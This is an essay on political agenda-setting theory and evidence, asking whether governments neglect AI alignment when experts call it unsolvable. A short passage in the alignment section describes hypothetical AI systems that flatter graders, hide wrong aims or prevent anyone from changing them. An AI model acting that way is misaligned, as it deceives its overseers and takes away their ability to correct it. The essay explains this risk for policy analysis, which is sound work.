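# Do Policymakers Neglect Problems Described as Unsolvable? Agenda-Setting Research and the Case of AI Alignment

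## What does it mean for an issue to be on the agenda, or to be called unsolvable?

Governments deal with only a small share of the problems people bring to them, and political scientists who study agenda-setting try to explain which ones. Many of them hold that officials tend to pass over a problem until somebody offers a workable solution, an idea best known from John Kingdon's "multiple streams" account of American policymaking (1984). Artificial intelligence is an unusual test of this idea because some researchers tell governments that nobody knows how to make AI safe once it is far more capable than people, and a few say that nobody ever will. Officials who believe them might drop AI risk as hopeless, or they might try to stop the technology.

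Both "on the agenda" and "unsolvable" have several meanings, and someone who mixes them up can get almost any answer to that question.

### Three agendas

The public agenda is the set of issues that voters care about. The governmental agenda is the set of issues that officials are discussing. The health-policy review *What Enables and Constrains the Inclusion of the Social Determinants of Health* quotes Kingdon's definition of it as the subjects to which officials and the people around them are paying "some serious attention". The decision agenda is the shorter list of issues on which officials are about to decide. A worry about AI is on the public agenda when it comes up in polls and conversation, on the governmental agenda when a committee holds a hearing about it, and on the decision agenda when party leaders schedule a vote on a bill. An issue can be higher or lower on each agenda, and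 it can be high on one while barely appearing on another.

Cobb and Elder drew a similar distinction before Kingdon did. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building* (1971), they separated the "systemic" agenda, all the controversies that a society accepts as proper matters for politics, from the "institutional" agenda of a particular body, such as a legislature's calendar or a court's docket. They expected the institutional agenda always to lag behind the systemic one, and proposed the general hypothesis that conflict grows as the gap widens. They thought war, depression and technological change would widen the gap most.

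Part of the lag occurs because decision makers give priority to items they have seen before. Some of these items return because nobody has settled them, as medical care did in the US Congress throughout the 1950s and early 1960s. Others, such as Social Security, need periodic adjustment. A new issue also needs a sponsor among the officials who control the agenda, and it may face a belief that government should not be involved in the subject. Cobb and Elder noted that for decades many Americans thought federal aid to education was improper, which kept Congress from seriously considering its merits.

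Public attention to an issue can influence legislators on some aspects of it and not others. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. Schiff found that public attention to AI led congressional attention to AI in general, but when the discussion was separated by framing, only discussion of AI's economic side had this influence. Discussion of its ethics did not, even though lawmakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing. AI can therefore be on the agenda without the danger from superhuman systems being on it, since a legislature can spend a whole session on AI and jobs.

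### Why each agenda has limited room

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed a model in which social problems compete for scarce public attention in the news media and other arenas of public discussion. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", which limits how many problems it can hold at one time. A problem that gets in must stay dramatic to keep its place against new ones.

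Zhu (1992) estimated some of these limits in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*. An American network newscast of the time ran about 22 minutes without advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* held seven or eight. More channels and magazines had increased the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered, and even less that they had increased the audience's capacity to care. When surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Hilgartner and Bosk added an emotional limit. People look first to the problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for the rest. This puts a danger that most people have never experienced at a disadvantage.

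Zhu turned the idea of competition into an equation:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}\,Q_{i,t-1} \; - \; c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}\,P_{t-1}$$

*P* is the share of the public that names an issue as the country's most important problem, and *Q* is the share that names a rival issue. *M* is the amount of news about the first issue, and *N* is the amount about the rival. All four are measured one period earlier, and *b* and *c* are strengths that the researcher estimates from data. The first sum represents recruitment, in which news about an issue attracts people who had been worried about something else. The second represents defection, in which news about rival issues draws people away. Because each term is a product, heavy coverage attracts few people when few are left to recruit, and an issue that many people name can lose the most when coverage shifts to its rivals.

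The test covered the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, week by week from June 1990 to April 1991. Zhu found that some issues competed with each other for attention, while in other pairs only one issue drew attention from the other. An earlier version of the model had suggested that studies of a single issue overstated the effect of news coverage by 30 to 78 percent because they left out competing issues.

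This is fairly weak evidence for a general law. The opinion data came from sixteen polls, with interpolation filling the gaps. Asking about the *most* important problem also creates some of the competition between issues, since one issue's share can rise only if the others' shares fall. The open-ended surveys are better evidence that the limit is real.

Officials hear about far more issues than they have time to address. A government can handle more of them by delegating work to committees and agencies, and several of these can study AI at once. Floor time, a leader's attention and the budget are much harder to expand. A warning about AI may therefore fail to reach the decision agenda simply because a war or a recession is already on it, even if no official has judged the problem hopeless. Anyone who wants to show that officials neglect a problem *because* experts call it unsolvable has to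 rule out this explanation.

### Conditions, problems and focusing events

Political scientists use the term "conditions" for the many bad things that people live with and don't expect government to do anything about, such as old age or, for most of history, bad weather. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) quotes Kingdon's account, in which conditions become problems "when we come to believe that we should do something about them".

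The word "should" matters because few people think they ought to do what they believe is impossible. Somebody who is convinced that nothing can be done about a danger, even a terrible one, therefore has a reason to classify it as a condition rather than a problem. People's "causal story", meaning whether they trace the danger to human choice or to fate, also affects how they classify it. If the prediction that governments will drop AI risk is right, this is one way it could happen. Officials would believe the warning but treat it roughly as they treat the eventual death of the sun, as a fact they can do nothing about.

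But people can believe that something should be done without knowing how to do it. Knaggård studied climate policy in Sweden and internationally from 1975 to 2007, using interviews, official documents and newspapers. Scientists such as the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had close ties to Sweden's Social Democratic government, persuaded officials that human emissions were changing the climate and should therefore fall. Some of those who argued for this view deliberately left open which policies would reduce emissions, and the view still took hold. This is one case, and a favourable one, because when emissions cause a problem, it is more or less clear that the remedy is to cut them. Still, it shows that a condition can become a political problem without a detailed solution.

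Officials often learn of a problem gradually, from statistics or complaints about an existing programme, but they sometimes learn of it all at once through a focusing event. This is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time, as Hurricane Katrina did in 2005 for flood defences on the Gulf Coast of the United States. Such events do not automatically lead to action. Thomas Birkland found in 1998, as Signé recounts, that their effect depends on the policy area, specifically on whether the public is already interested, whether the cause and the harm are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to make use of the event. An expert's warning about a machine that does not exist yet is not a focusing event, because the machine has not hurt anyone and officials have only an argument by which to judge the danger.

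### Alignment and superintelligence

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. People or other programs score the system's answers or actions, and the training process adjusts billions of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The resulting system may do what its developers wanted, or it may have picked up another habit that earned the same scores, such as telling graders what they like to hear. People can often spot and correct such habits in a weak system. Correction may fail with superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. Its overseers might be unable to tell good work from bad, and a system with the wrong aims might be able to hide them or prevent anyone from changing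 them. When experts tell a government that alignment is unsolved, they usually mean that nobody has a method they would trust to align a superintelligent system.

### Four meanings of "unsolvable"

"Unsolvable" can mean impossible in principle. In 1936, for example, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program will ever stop running. Some people argue in the same spirit that nobody can ever guarantee the behaviour of a superintelligent machine. But Turing's result rules out only a method that works for *all* programs, and engineers do prove things about particular programs that they have designed to be checkable. An argument that such a guarantee is impossible therefore has to show that the AI systems people would actually build cannot be checked in this way.

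Calling a problem unsolvable can also mean that nobody will solve it in the time available. For AI alignment, this means that a dangerous system will arrive before a method for controlling it, which an expert can believe while being quite hopeful about alignment research. Governments have some influence over both arrival times, since they can fund research into control methods or slow the development of dangerous systems, so an official who accepts this version has reason to act quickly.

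Someone who calls a problem unsolvable may also mean that a solution exists but nobody will accept its drawbacks. A speed limit of ten kilometres an hour could prevent nearly all of a country's road deaths, but no country imposes one. Perhaps developers could make AI much safer by building only systems that are slower, narrower and more expensive to check. Whether those drawbacks are unacceptable is a political question on which engineers have no special authority, and the answer can change after a disaster.

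The weakest meaning of "unsolvable" is that nobody yet knows how to solve the problem. In 1985 doctors had no drug that could control HIV; by 1996 they had combinations that did. Calling a problem unsolvable in this sense describes what is known now and doesn't predict whether that will change. By itself, it is a reason to fund research, but it becomes a reason to stop the activity creating the danger if the harm may come before anyone finds a solution.

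Speakers and the people who report their words switch between these meanings. "We do not know how to control such a system" becomes "such a system cannot be controlled." A listener who hears the second version will think research money is wasted, when the speaker may have been asking for more of it. Evidence about how officials respond to "unsolvable" problems is therefore hard to interpret unless one knows which version they heard.

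### A missing technical solution and a missing policy response

A technical solution removes the danger from the thing itself. For AI, this would be a way to make a system reliably safe. A policy response is anything a government can do about a problem, such as paying for research, regulating, ordering a pause or imposing a ban. Either can exist without the other. For example, carmakers had the three-point seat belt from 1959, but Britain did not require people in front seats to wear one until 1983.

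The opposite case is a hazard that nobody can make safe but a government can ban. Lawn darts were a garden game, popular in the United States, in which players threw heavy, metal-tipped darts at a ring on the grass. The weight and tip that made a dart stick in the ground could also drive it through a child's skull, and no manufacturer could remove the danger without changing the game. Regulators first tried warning labels and a rule against selling the darts as toys. In 1988, after darts had killed three children, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned their sale without waiting for someone to invent a safe metal dart.

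Superintelligence is much harder to ban than lawn darts, which anyone can recognise and no company or army depends on having. A government that wanted to prohibit superintelligence would have to define it before it exists, detect people building it, and worry about what other countries were doing. These are serious objections to a ban, but they are different in kind from the claim that alignment is impossible, and a person can accept either while rejecting the other.

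When writers on agenda-setting say that a problem needs a solution, they generally mean something that a government could do. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 4*, a guide to using research in health policy, says that a problem is "very unlikely to reach a decision agenda" if it does not fit well with options people think viable. It counts an option as viable if it is technically feasible, fits prevailing values and the public mood, and is acceptable in its cost and likely political support. The technical feasibility of a ban on superintelligence would depend on whether inspectors could find the computers and the people using them. An official could therefore vote for a ban while thinking alignment is hopeless, or vote against it because of doubts about inspection, without having any opinion on alignment.

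## Why would policymakers pass over a problem that has no solution?

Kingdon's answer is mainly about timing. An accident or an election can turn officials' attention to a new problem within days, but specialists usually need years to prepare a proposal that could become law. If nobody has a proposal ready when officials turn to the problem, they will probably move on before anybody finishes one.

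Kingdon came to this view after 247 interviews in the late 1970s with congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and others who worked on federal health and transport policy. He found that different people noticed problems, developed options and made choices, and that they did so at different times and often not in that order. In the textbook account of government, officials take these steps in sequence and choose the best option. Kingdon described the work he had studied as three "streams", which gave the multiple streams framework its name.

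### The three streams

The problem stream is the set of problems that compete for officials' attention. Climate change entered it partly through Charles Keeling's measurements, which began in the late 1950s and showed that carbon dioxide in the air kept rising.

In the policy stream, specialists such as academics, congressional staff, interest group analysts and budget office staff work out proposals. Many of them stay with one subject for decades while elected officials come and go. Kingdon pictured their ideas floating in a "policy primeval soup", where a few combine and survive and most disappear.

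The politics stream covers the national mood, the balance of organised interests, and changes in government or in the makeup of the legislature. A new president may want a proposal that the previous one refused to consider, even though neither the problem nor the proposal has changed.

### How a proposal survives

Specialists spend much of their time getting other people used to an idea. They try it out over lunch, publish articles about it, testify at hearings and draft bills that have no chance of passing that year. Kingdon called this "softening up". It can take a long time, and the idea usually changes as other specialists object to parts of it.

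Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, list the tests Kingdon thought a proposal had to pass. One is technical feasibility, or whether the policy would work if a government carried it out. When Britain privatised its state industries, feasibility was less of an obstacle for telephones than for railways. A proposal must also fit the values of specialists in the subject. Rationing sugar would probably reduce tooth decay, and wartime Britain had the machinery to do it, but few health experts would suggest it in peacetime. The cost has to be tolerable too, which is why many ideas survive only in a reduced form. Specialists also ask whether the public would accept the proposal and whether elected officials might be receptive to it.

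People can influence all of these judgments. The political scientist Sarah Pralle, who applied Kingdon's framework to climate change in 2009, pointed out that even budget limits, which look objective, are open to interpretation. In Kingdon's sense, therefore, a problem has no solution until a proposal passes the tests, even if engineers already have a fix.

### The window, and what Kingdon predicts

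A policy window is a short period in which somebody can bring together a problem, a proposal and favourable politics. Some windows open on a schedule, with an election, a budget or the expiry of an old law, and others open after a disaster, but most close before anyone uses them.

A "policy entrepreneur" does the joining. This is someone, such as a politician, lobbyist or academic, who is willing to work for years on a favourite proposal. Kingdon wrote that such "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They need a proposal before the window opens because there will be little time to write one afterwards.

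According to Kingdon, a worrying problem can reach the governmental agenda by itself, and so can a subject that a new administration cares about. A subject is much more likely to reach the decision agenda when a problem, a proposal and political support are combined. A problem without a proposal may therefore get hearings, speeches and a commission of inquiry, but it is unlikely to get a vote.

This is a claim about probability. Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, state the framework's core hypothesis in the same way: agenda change becomes *more likely* if a window opens, the streams are ready to be joined, and an entrepreneur promotes the change. A single unsolved problem can't confirm or refute this, whether or not it reaches a vote. A test has to compare many problems, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams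 and Policy Ambiguity*, report that critics find much of the large literature on Kingdon too loose to provide one.

Cairney and Zahariadis also offer a stronger version, in which attention to a problem may rise and last *only* when policymakers know that a solution already exists. When experts call a danger unsolvable, legislators could keep holding worried hearings about it for years without voting on anything if Kingdon's version is right. If the stronger version is right, the hearings themselves should become rare.

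### The garbage can

Kingdon adapted his streams from the theory in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) based this theory on studies of universities, which they regarded as "organized anarchies". The members of such an organisation have unclear and inconsistent goals, do not really understand how it works, and come and go from its decision-making. A meeting meant to make a decision is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them.

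The theory has four streams: problems, solutions, participants and "choice opportunities", which are occasions when the organisation is expected to decide something. Solutions exist before anybody asks for them. The paper's example is a computer, which is "an answer actively looking for a question" because people who have one will look for work it could do.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation. Each problem needs a certain amount of effort, or "energy", to resolve. Participants have some energy to give in each period, and a "solution coefficient" between 0 and 1 determines how much of it does any good. The organisation makes choice *j* in the first period *t* in which

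$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_s E_{j,s} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in P_{j,t}} r_i$$

*E* is the energy that participants put into the choice in period *s*, and α is the solution coefficient, so the left side is all the useful effort spent on the choice so far. On the right, *P* is the set of problems attached to the choice at that moment, and *r* is the energy each of them needs. Participants work on one choice at a time and go to whichever looked closest to a decision at the end of the previous period. Problems move by much the same rule. Some choices are closed to some problems or participants.

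A small example shows how these rules affect an unsolvable problem. Suppose a town council has two members who each bring one unit of energy to every meeting. With a coefficient of 0.6, together they supply 1.2 useful units per meeting. Poison has seeped into the town's groundwater and nobody knows how to remove it, so this problem needs 50 units, far more than the council will ever have. The town's sewers also leak, and fixing them needs 3.3 units. Both problems can come up in discussions of water rates, the park or housing, but not of festival lights or school repairs. At the fourth meeting the school boiler breaks, a problem that needs 1.1 units and can come up only under school repairs.

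| Meeting | New item | Where the groundwater and sewers come up | What the council decides | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water rates | Water rates | Nothing | – |
| 2 | Riverside park | Park | Water rates | Flight |
| 3 | Festival lights | Park, which nobody works on | Festival lights | Oversight |
| 4 | School repairs | Park, which nobody works on | School repairs | Resolution |
| 5 | Housing plan | Housing plan | Park | Flight |

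At the first meeting, the two problems together need 53.3 units, so the council cannot settle the water rates. The park plan then arrives with nothing attached, which makes it look much closer to a decision, and both problems and both members move to it. The council then passes the water rates, which no longer have any problems attached. Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by "flight". The council approves the festival lights by "oversight", deciding quickly while the problems are attached to something else. Only the school repairs are decided by "resolution", in which the council works on a problem until it has dealt with it.

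The council has made four decisions in five meetings. It worked on the groundwater at three of those meetings, but the water is still as poisonous as before.

But the sewers have done no better, although the council could have fixed them in three meetings spent on nothing else. The effort people put into a choice stays with that choice, so the council starts from nothing each time the sewers move to a new item. The same thing often happened in the original simulation, in which every problem in a run needed the same amount of energy. Each run had 20 periods, 10 choices, 10 participants and 20 problems, with the coefficient fixed at 0.6. Cohen and colleagues did 324 runs, testing 81 kinds of organisation with four orders of arrival each. On average, the organisation made nine of its ten choices and left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of choices resolved any problem. Even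 under the lightest load, when participants had three times as much useful energy as the problems required, the figure was just 55 percent.

The garbage can model is therefore weak support for the idea that governments neglect problems *because* they have no solution, since it predicts that officials will leave many solvable problems alone too. The simulation has no separate solutions that could fit one problem and not another, only the coefficient, which is the same for every problem. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts criticized this in 2001, when they argued that the computer model had little to do with the theory it was supposed to represent. They also objected that participants tend to move together from choice to choice, as the two council members do.

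The model is more useful for describing what neglect can look like. Suppose legislators brought up the danger from superintelligent AI while debating bills on computer chips, child safety and electricity, then dropped the subject and passed all three. They would appear to be working on the problem even though they had done nothing about it.

Kingdon's streams are more orderly than the garbage can model. Howlett, McConnell and Perl note in *Kingdon à la Carte* that he expected only certain combinations of problems and ideas to be possible, and they quote his remark that "everything cannot interact with everything else". The tests in the policy stream rule out many of the other combinations. Kingdon added these tests to the garbage can model, and because of them his theory, unlike the original simulation, makes a specific prediction about problems with no solution.

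### Choosing problems that have solutions

Besides timing, such problems may lose out because officials avoid them on purpose. In *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977), Jack Walker studied how senators used the time left over from budgets, expiring laws and emergencies, which take up most of their calendar and leave them little choice. He looked at three safety laws, on cars, coal mines and workplaces, which Congress passed between 1966 and 1970. He concluded that an issue had a better chance if it affected many people, if there was convincing evidence that it was serious, and if it had an easily understood solution.

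A senator who wants to be known for achieving something has a reason to prefer issues with an easily understood solution. A law requiring carmakers to build safer cars is easy to explain to voters, and the senator can point to it afterwards. But a simple measure that does little may attract more sponsors than a complicated one that works. Walker's cases were also all successes, so they cannot show how often senators turned down an issue because it lacked a solution.

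Aaron Wildavsky, who helped found the academic study of policy analysis, argued in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) that a difficulty is a problem only if something can be done about it. This is good advice for analysts, whose job on this view is to find a version of the difficulty that a government can handle. For example, a government that can't prevent earthquakes can still require builders to design for them.

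Wildavsky's definition, however, makes it impossible to test the claim that governments neglect problems that have no solution. If a difficulty that nobody can do anything about is not a problem, there are no such problems to neglect. To test the claim, researchers would first have to identify dangers in some other way, such as by the harm experts expect from them, and then ask whether officials think they can do anything about them.

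### Solutions that look for problems

Some people start with a solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon's best-known example is urban public transport, whose supporters first asked for federal money to relieve traffic jams. When pollution became a national worry, they presented buses and trains as a way to clean the air, and after the oil shortages of the 1970s, as a way to save fuel.

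*How Solutions Chase Problems* (Béland and Howlett, 2016) explains this idea with "instrument constituencies", groups of people united by support for a particular policy tool rather than by concern about a particular problem. Members may be academics who designed the tool, consultants paid to install it, or officials who already run it elsewhere. Emissions trading has such a constituency. The United States adopted it in 1990 to reduce the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain, and the European Union began using it for carbon dioxide in 2005. *Who Is a Stream?* (Mukherjee and Howlett, 2015) had already placed such groups in Kingdon's framework, as the people who make up the policy stream.

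If many problems find sponsors this way, a problem that no existing tool fits is at a further disadvantage. Scientists may warn about it, but it lacks the lobbyists, consultants and officials who would have raised it to find a use for a tool they already had.

The same process can also help an unsolved problem reach the decision agenda, though perhaps not in a form its original advocates would like. When a window opens, officials who feel they must do something will turn to whatever policy is ready. Its supporters can tell them that it deals with the new danger, and officials may not have the time or expertise to disagree. They would then pass a law that did little about the problem, which could be worse than nothing if everyone believed the matter was settled.

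### Advice for campaigners

Pralle's article on climate change used the theory to advise campaigners. She argued that they had to convince the public and officials that action was possible as well as necessary. In her view, they should talk about existing technologies, such as efficient lighting and heating, and avoid suggesting that everyone must wait for an invention. She also wanted them to describe the jobs that clean energy could create and to compare the cost of acting with the larger cost of doing nothing. She recommended this comparison partly because Downs had argued that people lose interest in a problem when a solution looks too expensive.

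Pralle's advice applied Kingdon's framework but did not test it. She admitted that nobody had clear answers about how to make people care more, and called for more research. In one survey, most respondents wanted governments to act on climate change immediately, even at major cost. The survey did not show whether they thought effective solutions existed, the belief most relevant to the theory.

Campaigners who follow this advice can also overdo it. Pralle reported that many Americans already believed, wrongly, that their government was dealing with climate change, and people who think a problem is being dealt with feel free to worry about something else. She therefore wanted campaigners to publish regular comparisons of what each rich country had promised and what it had done. Campaigners had to convey both that governments could solve the problem and that they had not yet done so, which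 is harder than conveying either point alone.

Pralle also suggested presenting climate policy as energy policy, since voters were worried about the price of oil and dependence on foreign suppliers. This would attach the climate problem to solutions that had more support. But drilling companies also had a solution to expensive foreign oil. As Pralle warned, calls for American energy independence had already increased support for offshore drilling, which can make climate change worse.

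## How good is the evidence that missing solutions keep problems off the agenda?

Hundreds of researchers have applied Kingdon's framework, but hardly any have recorded whether a problem had a solution and then checked what officials did about the problem. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, drawn from interviews with insiders, case studies of laws that passed, and experiments on related questions.

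### Kingdon's interviews and cases

Kingdon interviewed health and transport specialists in four yearly rounds, from 1976 to 1979, so he could track subjects as they rose and fell on the agenda rather than rely on what people remembered after a law had passed. He also compiled 23 case studies, some of them about changes that never happened.

One that fits his theory well is the health maintenance organisation, a scheme in which members pay a fixed fee in advance for all their care. In 1970 officials in the Nixon administration were worried about the cost of public health insurance, and a doctor named Paul Ellwood brought them the idea more or less ready to use. The administration adopted it within weeks.

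No national health insurance plan passed under President Carter, although interest was high and several plans were available. Senator Edward Kennedy had one, Senator Russell Long had a narrower one for catastrophic medical bills, and the administration had its own. Reformers couldn't agree on any of them, and money was tight. The case shows that a problem can stall even when several solutions are available, but it tells us little about problems that have none.

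Kingdon's interviews are good evidence that policy professionals asked whether a proposal would work and treated unworkable ones as a waste of time. But he could ask only about subjects that somebody in Washington was discussing or had discussed, so a danger that everyone had dismissed as hopeless years earlier would probably not have come up. Health and transport also had many existing programmes and specialists promoting proposals, so they contained few problems that nobody had any idea how to solve.

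### What later researchers tested

Two reviews in 2016 examined how other researchers had used the framework. Michael Jones and colleagues started from 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon, and found only 311 that really applied the framework. These covered 65 countries, which suggests that Kingdon's ideas can be applied in many political settings. But 88 percent relied on qualitative methods alone, and only 39 of the 311 stated clear hypotheses.

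Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, read 41 studies closely. Most came from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the framework's leading developers, compiled to illustrate the best recent work. Even in this favourable sample, only three studies tested hypotheses.

Those three studies provide little evidence about missing solutions. Robinson and Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found that the same people took part in identifying problems and designing solutions. This counts against Kingdon's model of separate streams. If this overlap is common, a problem that gets attention may get a proposal quite quickly, because the people who noticed it can start writing one. Michael Howlett used Canadian data to show that policy windows that open on a schedule, such as after elections, are far more common than random ones, so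 specialists without a proposal can often expect another chance. The remaining study, by Copeland and James, worked with broad propositions, many specific to their own case.

Some of the case studies, however, suggest that governments don't always need a finished plan before they act on a problem. Xufeng Zhu, who studied policymaking in China, found that a proposal's technical *infeasibility* helped bring about change, which Cairney and Jones say "almost contradicts" a key part of Kingdon's theory. They also cite several studies in which governments adopted a solution so vague that somebody else, sometimes at another level of government, later had to work out what it meant.

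Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2021) made a more systematic comparison in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*. They studied cases from 20 countries on four continents using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. They identified two combinations that led to policy change and four that led to more "civic space", meaning more freedom for people to organise and speak up. They concluded that effective campaigners often have to win this freedom before anyone can discuss a problem or whether its solutions are feasible. Where that freedom is missing, officials may see no feasible solution to a problem because nobody has been free to propose one.

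### Feasibility on the Gulf Coast

*Understanding local policymaking* (Liu, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known attempt to rank Kingdon's tests by importance. It analysed 271 in-depth interviews with people involved in local policy in three areas of the US Gulf Coast. Each interview was coded for what the person thought had put issues on the local agenda and what they thought had decided the choice between options.

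Interviewees thought an option's success depended more on whether it was compatible with existing policies and regulations than on whether it was technically feasible or fitted people's values. When setting priorities, they gave more weight to the budget and to feedback reaching the local government than to statistics about a problem or to focusing events.

Feasibility may matter in local government even if people seldom mention it. Local governments mostly deal with matters such as drains, roads and zoning, for which workable methods exist. If nearly every option under discussion is feasible, feasibility can't decide between them, and people have little reason to mention it. Feasibility also overlaps with resemblance to existing policy, because officials have already seen similar options work.

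The result still suggests that the missing technical solution may not explain everything. A new kind of danger, such as one from superintelligent AI, has few existing policies for a proposal to fit. On this evidence, that poor fit could hold a proposal back at least as much as the lack of a technical remedy. However, the interviews record what people believed about the process, and nobody checked those beliefs against a list of the options that councils had adopted and rejected.

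### What politicians pay attention to

Asking politicians how they decide what to ignore gives more direct evidence. For *Surviving Information Overload*, Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed fourteen of the most powerful politicians in Belgium in 2013, seven ministers and seven party leaders. They made up most of the Dutch-speaking political elite, which had about twenty members.

Several of them described what the researchers call an "efficacy heuristic". They concentrated on a few matters where they expected to succeed and deliberately neglected others. The researchers say they chose battles they wanted to win and also "battles they feel they can win". One minister had told an important advisory commission not to come back the following month with the same request, because the answer would still be no. Another had picked a single large unresolved issue and cared about little else.

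These interviews are the most direct support for the idea that politicians avoid hopeless problems on purpose. But the researchers point out that politicians mentioned this habit without being asked about it, so the interviews show that it exists but not how common it is. The minister with the large unresolved issue also complicates the idea, since a politician who wants to be remembered for an achievement may prefer a problem that nobody has solved.

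Experiments could show whether solvability *causes* attention, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Walgrave's INFOPOL project began in 2012 partly because little was known about how politicians learn of available solutions. In experiments, researchers showed politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel short summaries of information and asked how likely they were to read the rest. Politicians were more interested when the summary described a conflict between political actors, or held politicians responsible, than when the conflict or the responsibility lay elsewhere. They also paid more attention to information from the news media than to the same information in a personal email.

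Parliamentary records are consistent with this. According to the Comparative Agendas Project, an international network that tracks political attention, Julie Sevenans and Rens Vliegenthart found that members of parliament in Belgium (1999 to 2008) and the Netherlands (1995 to 2011) asked more questions in response to news coverage when it emphasised conflict. A dispute over a problem with no solution might therefore attract more attention than a smaller problem that people agree how to fix.

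In the largest experiment, researchers at Aarhus University emailed 6,281 candidates a month before Denmark's 2021 local elections, offering a short report on either climate change or public schools. Each email advertised statistics, citizens' opinions, party positions or media coverage, chosen at random. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?* (2024) reports that about a quarter of the candidates clicked on the link. The share was 26.9 percent for statistics, 26.5 for citizens' opinions, 24.4 for party positions and 23.2 for media coverage. The gap between statistics and media coverage was wider among candidates who already held seats, at 28.9 percent versus 18.9.

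Campaigning politicians were thus willing to learn about a problem from figures that offered no solution. But neither problem was hopeless, since Danish councils run the schools and already have climate policies. Schools got more clicks than climate change (27.2 percent against 23.4), which could equally reflect a preference for the more manageable problem or the fact that schools are the councils' own responsibility.

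The researchers then interviewed eighteen of the candidates. Some said they wished they could disregard populist parties that campaign on problems which are "difficult or impossible to solve", but could not quite do so because these parties might influence voters. These candidates saw unsolvability as a reason to ignore a problem, but competition for votes pushed them to pay attention to it.

More recent work has not filled the gap. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a large study of American state legislatures which found that local concerns and cues from national politics both shape what lawmakers attend to. Signé gives policymakers four strategies for getting a proposal adopted, but bases them on a review of existing literature rather than a new test. None of the experiments with politicians described here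 ran the obvious test of giving all of them the same account of a danger, telling a random half that experts know how to remove it and the other half that nobody does, and then seeing who wants to hear more.

### Why the case studies mislead

Most case studies begin with a law that passed and work backwards, so they don't show how often problems that never led to a law also had a ready solution. Suppose that for 36 of 40 new laws, or 90 percent, a solution was ready before officials took up the problem. If 54 of another 60 problems that never came to a vote also had a ready solution, the rate would be the same, and having a solution would have made no difference. A researcher who looked only at the laws would wrongly see strong support for Kingdon. Few studies examine cases in which the streams failed to join, though two of the 41 studies that Cairney and Jones read did so, Valéry Ridde's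 on Burkina Faso and one on India.

Feasibility is also hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known. A policy that worked seems to have been feasible all along, and people remember the flaws of a proposal that failed. To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to rely on judgments of feasibility recorded before the outcome was known. Even those may be misleading, because an official who disliked a proposal for political reasons may have called it impractical to give a more acceptable reason for opposing it.

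The most serious difficulty is that attention produces solutions. When a government begins to worry about a problem, it funds research, companies see a market, and ambitious officials start drafting proposals. A few years later the problem has both attention and a solution, and it is easy to mistake which came first. Anyone who compared problems at that point would find that the ones with solutions got more attention, even if no official had cared whether a solution existed.

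A better test would start from a list of dangers made for some other purpose, such as an expert ranking of risks. Researchers would record what specialists said about solutions to each danger in the year the list was made, then count the hearings and votes on it over the next ten years. Databases of hearings and laws already exist for many countries, but someone would still have to do the laborious work of coding whether each problem had a solution at the start.

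### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Without such a test, we can look at a case in which legislators knew that no adequate solution existed and acted anyway. American cars of the 1960s polluted city air with carbon monoxide, unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) and nitrogen oxides. A 1965 federal law allowed the government to limit these emissions but required regulators to consider technical feasibility and cost.

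The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission limits that no car in production came close to meeting. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 percent from the level of 1970 models, starting with 1975 cars, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent from the level of 1971 models, starting a year later. The 90 percent figure came from federal scientists' estimates of how clean the air had to be to protect people's health. The controls had to last for 50,000 miles, and a manufacturer could be fined up to $10,000 for every car that broke the rules.

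Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production in 1975. Senator Edmund Muskie, its chief author, told the Senate that Congress should decide what public health required, and that industry might have to do things that seemed impossible at the time. The Senate passed the bill 73 to 0.

The technology did arrive, but late. The carmakers asked for more time, and after a court fight the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year, with weaker limits in the meantime. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which helps to burn off the carbon monoxide and leftover fuel in the exhaust. Lead in petrol ruins a converter, so the agency had also made larger filling stations sell unleaded fuel. Congress granted further delays and in 1977 loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. The original limit on hydrocarbons took effect in 1980 and the one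 on carbon monoxide in 1981, five and six years behind schedule.

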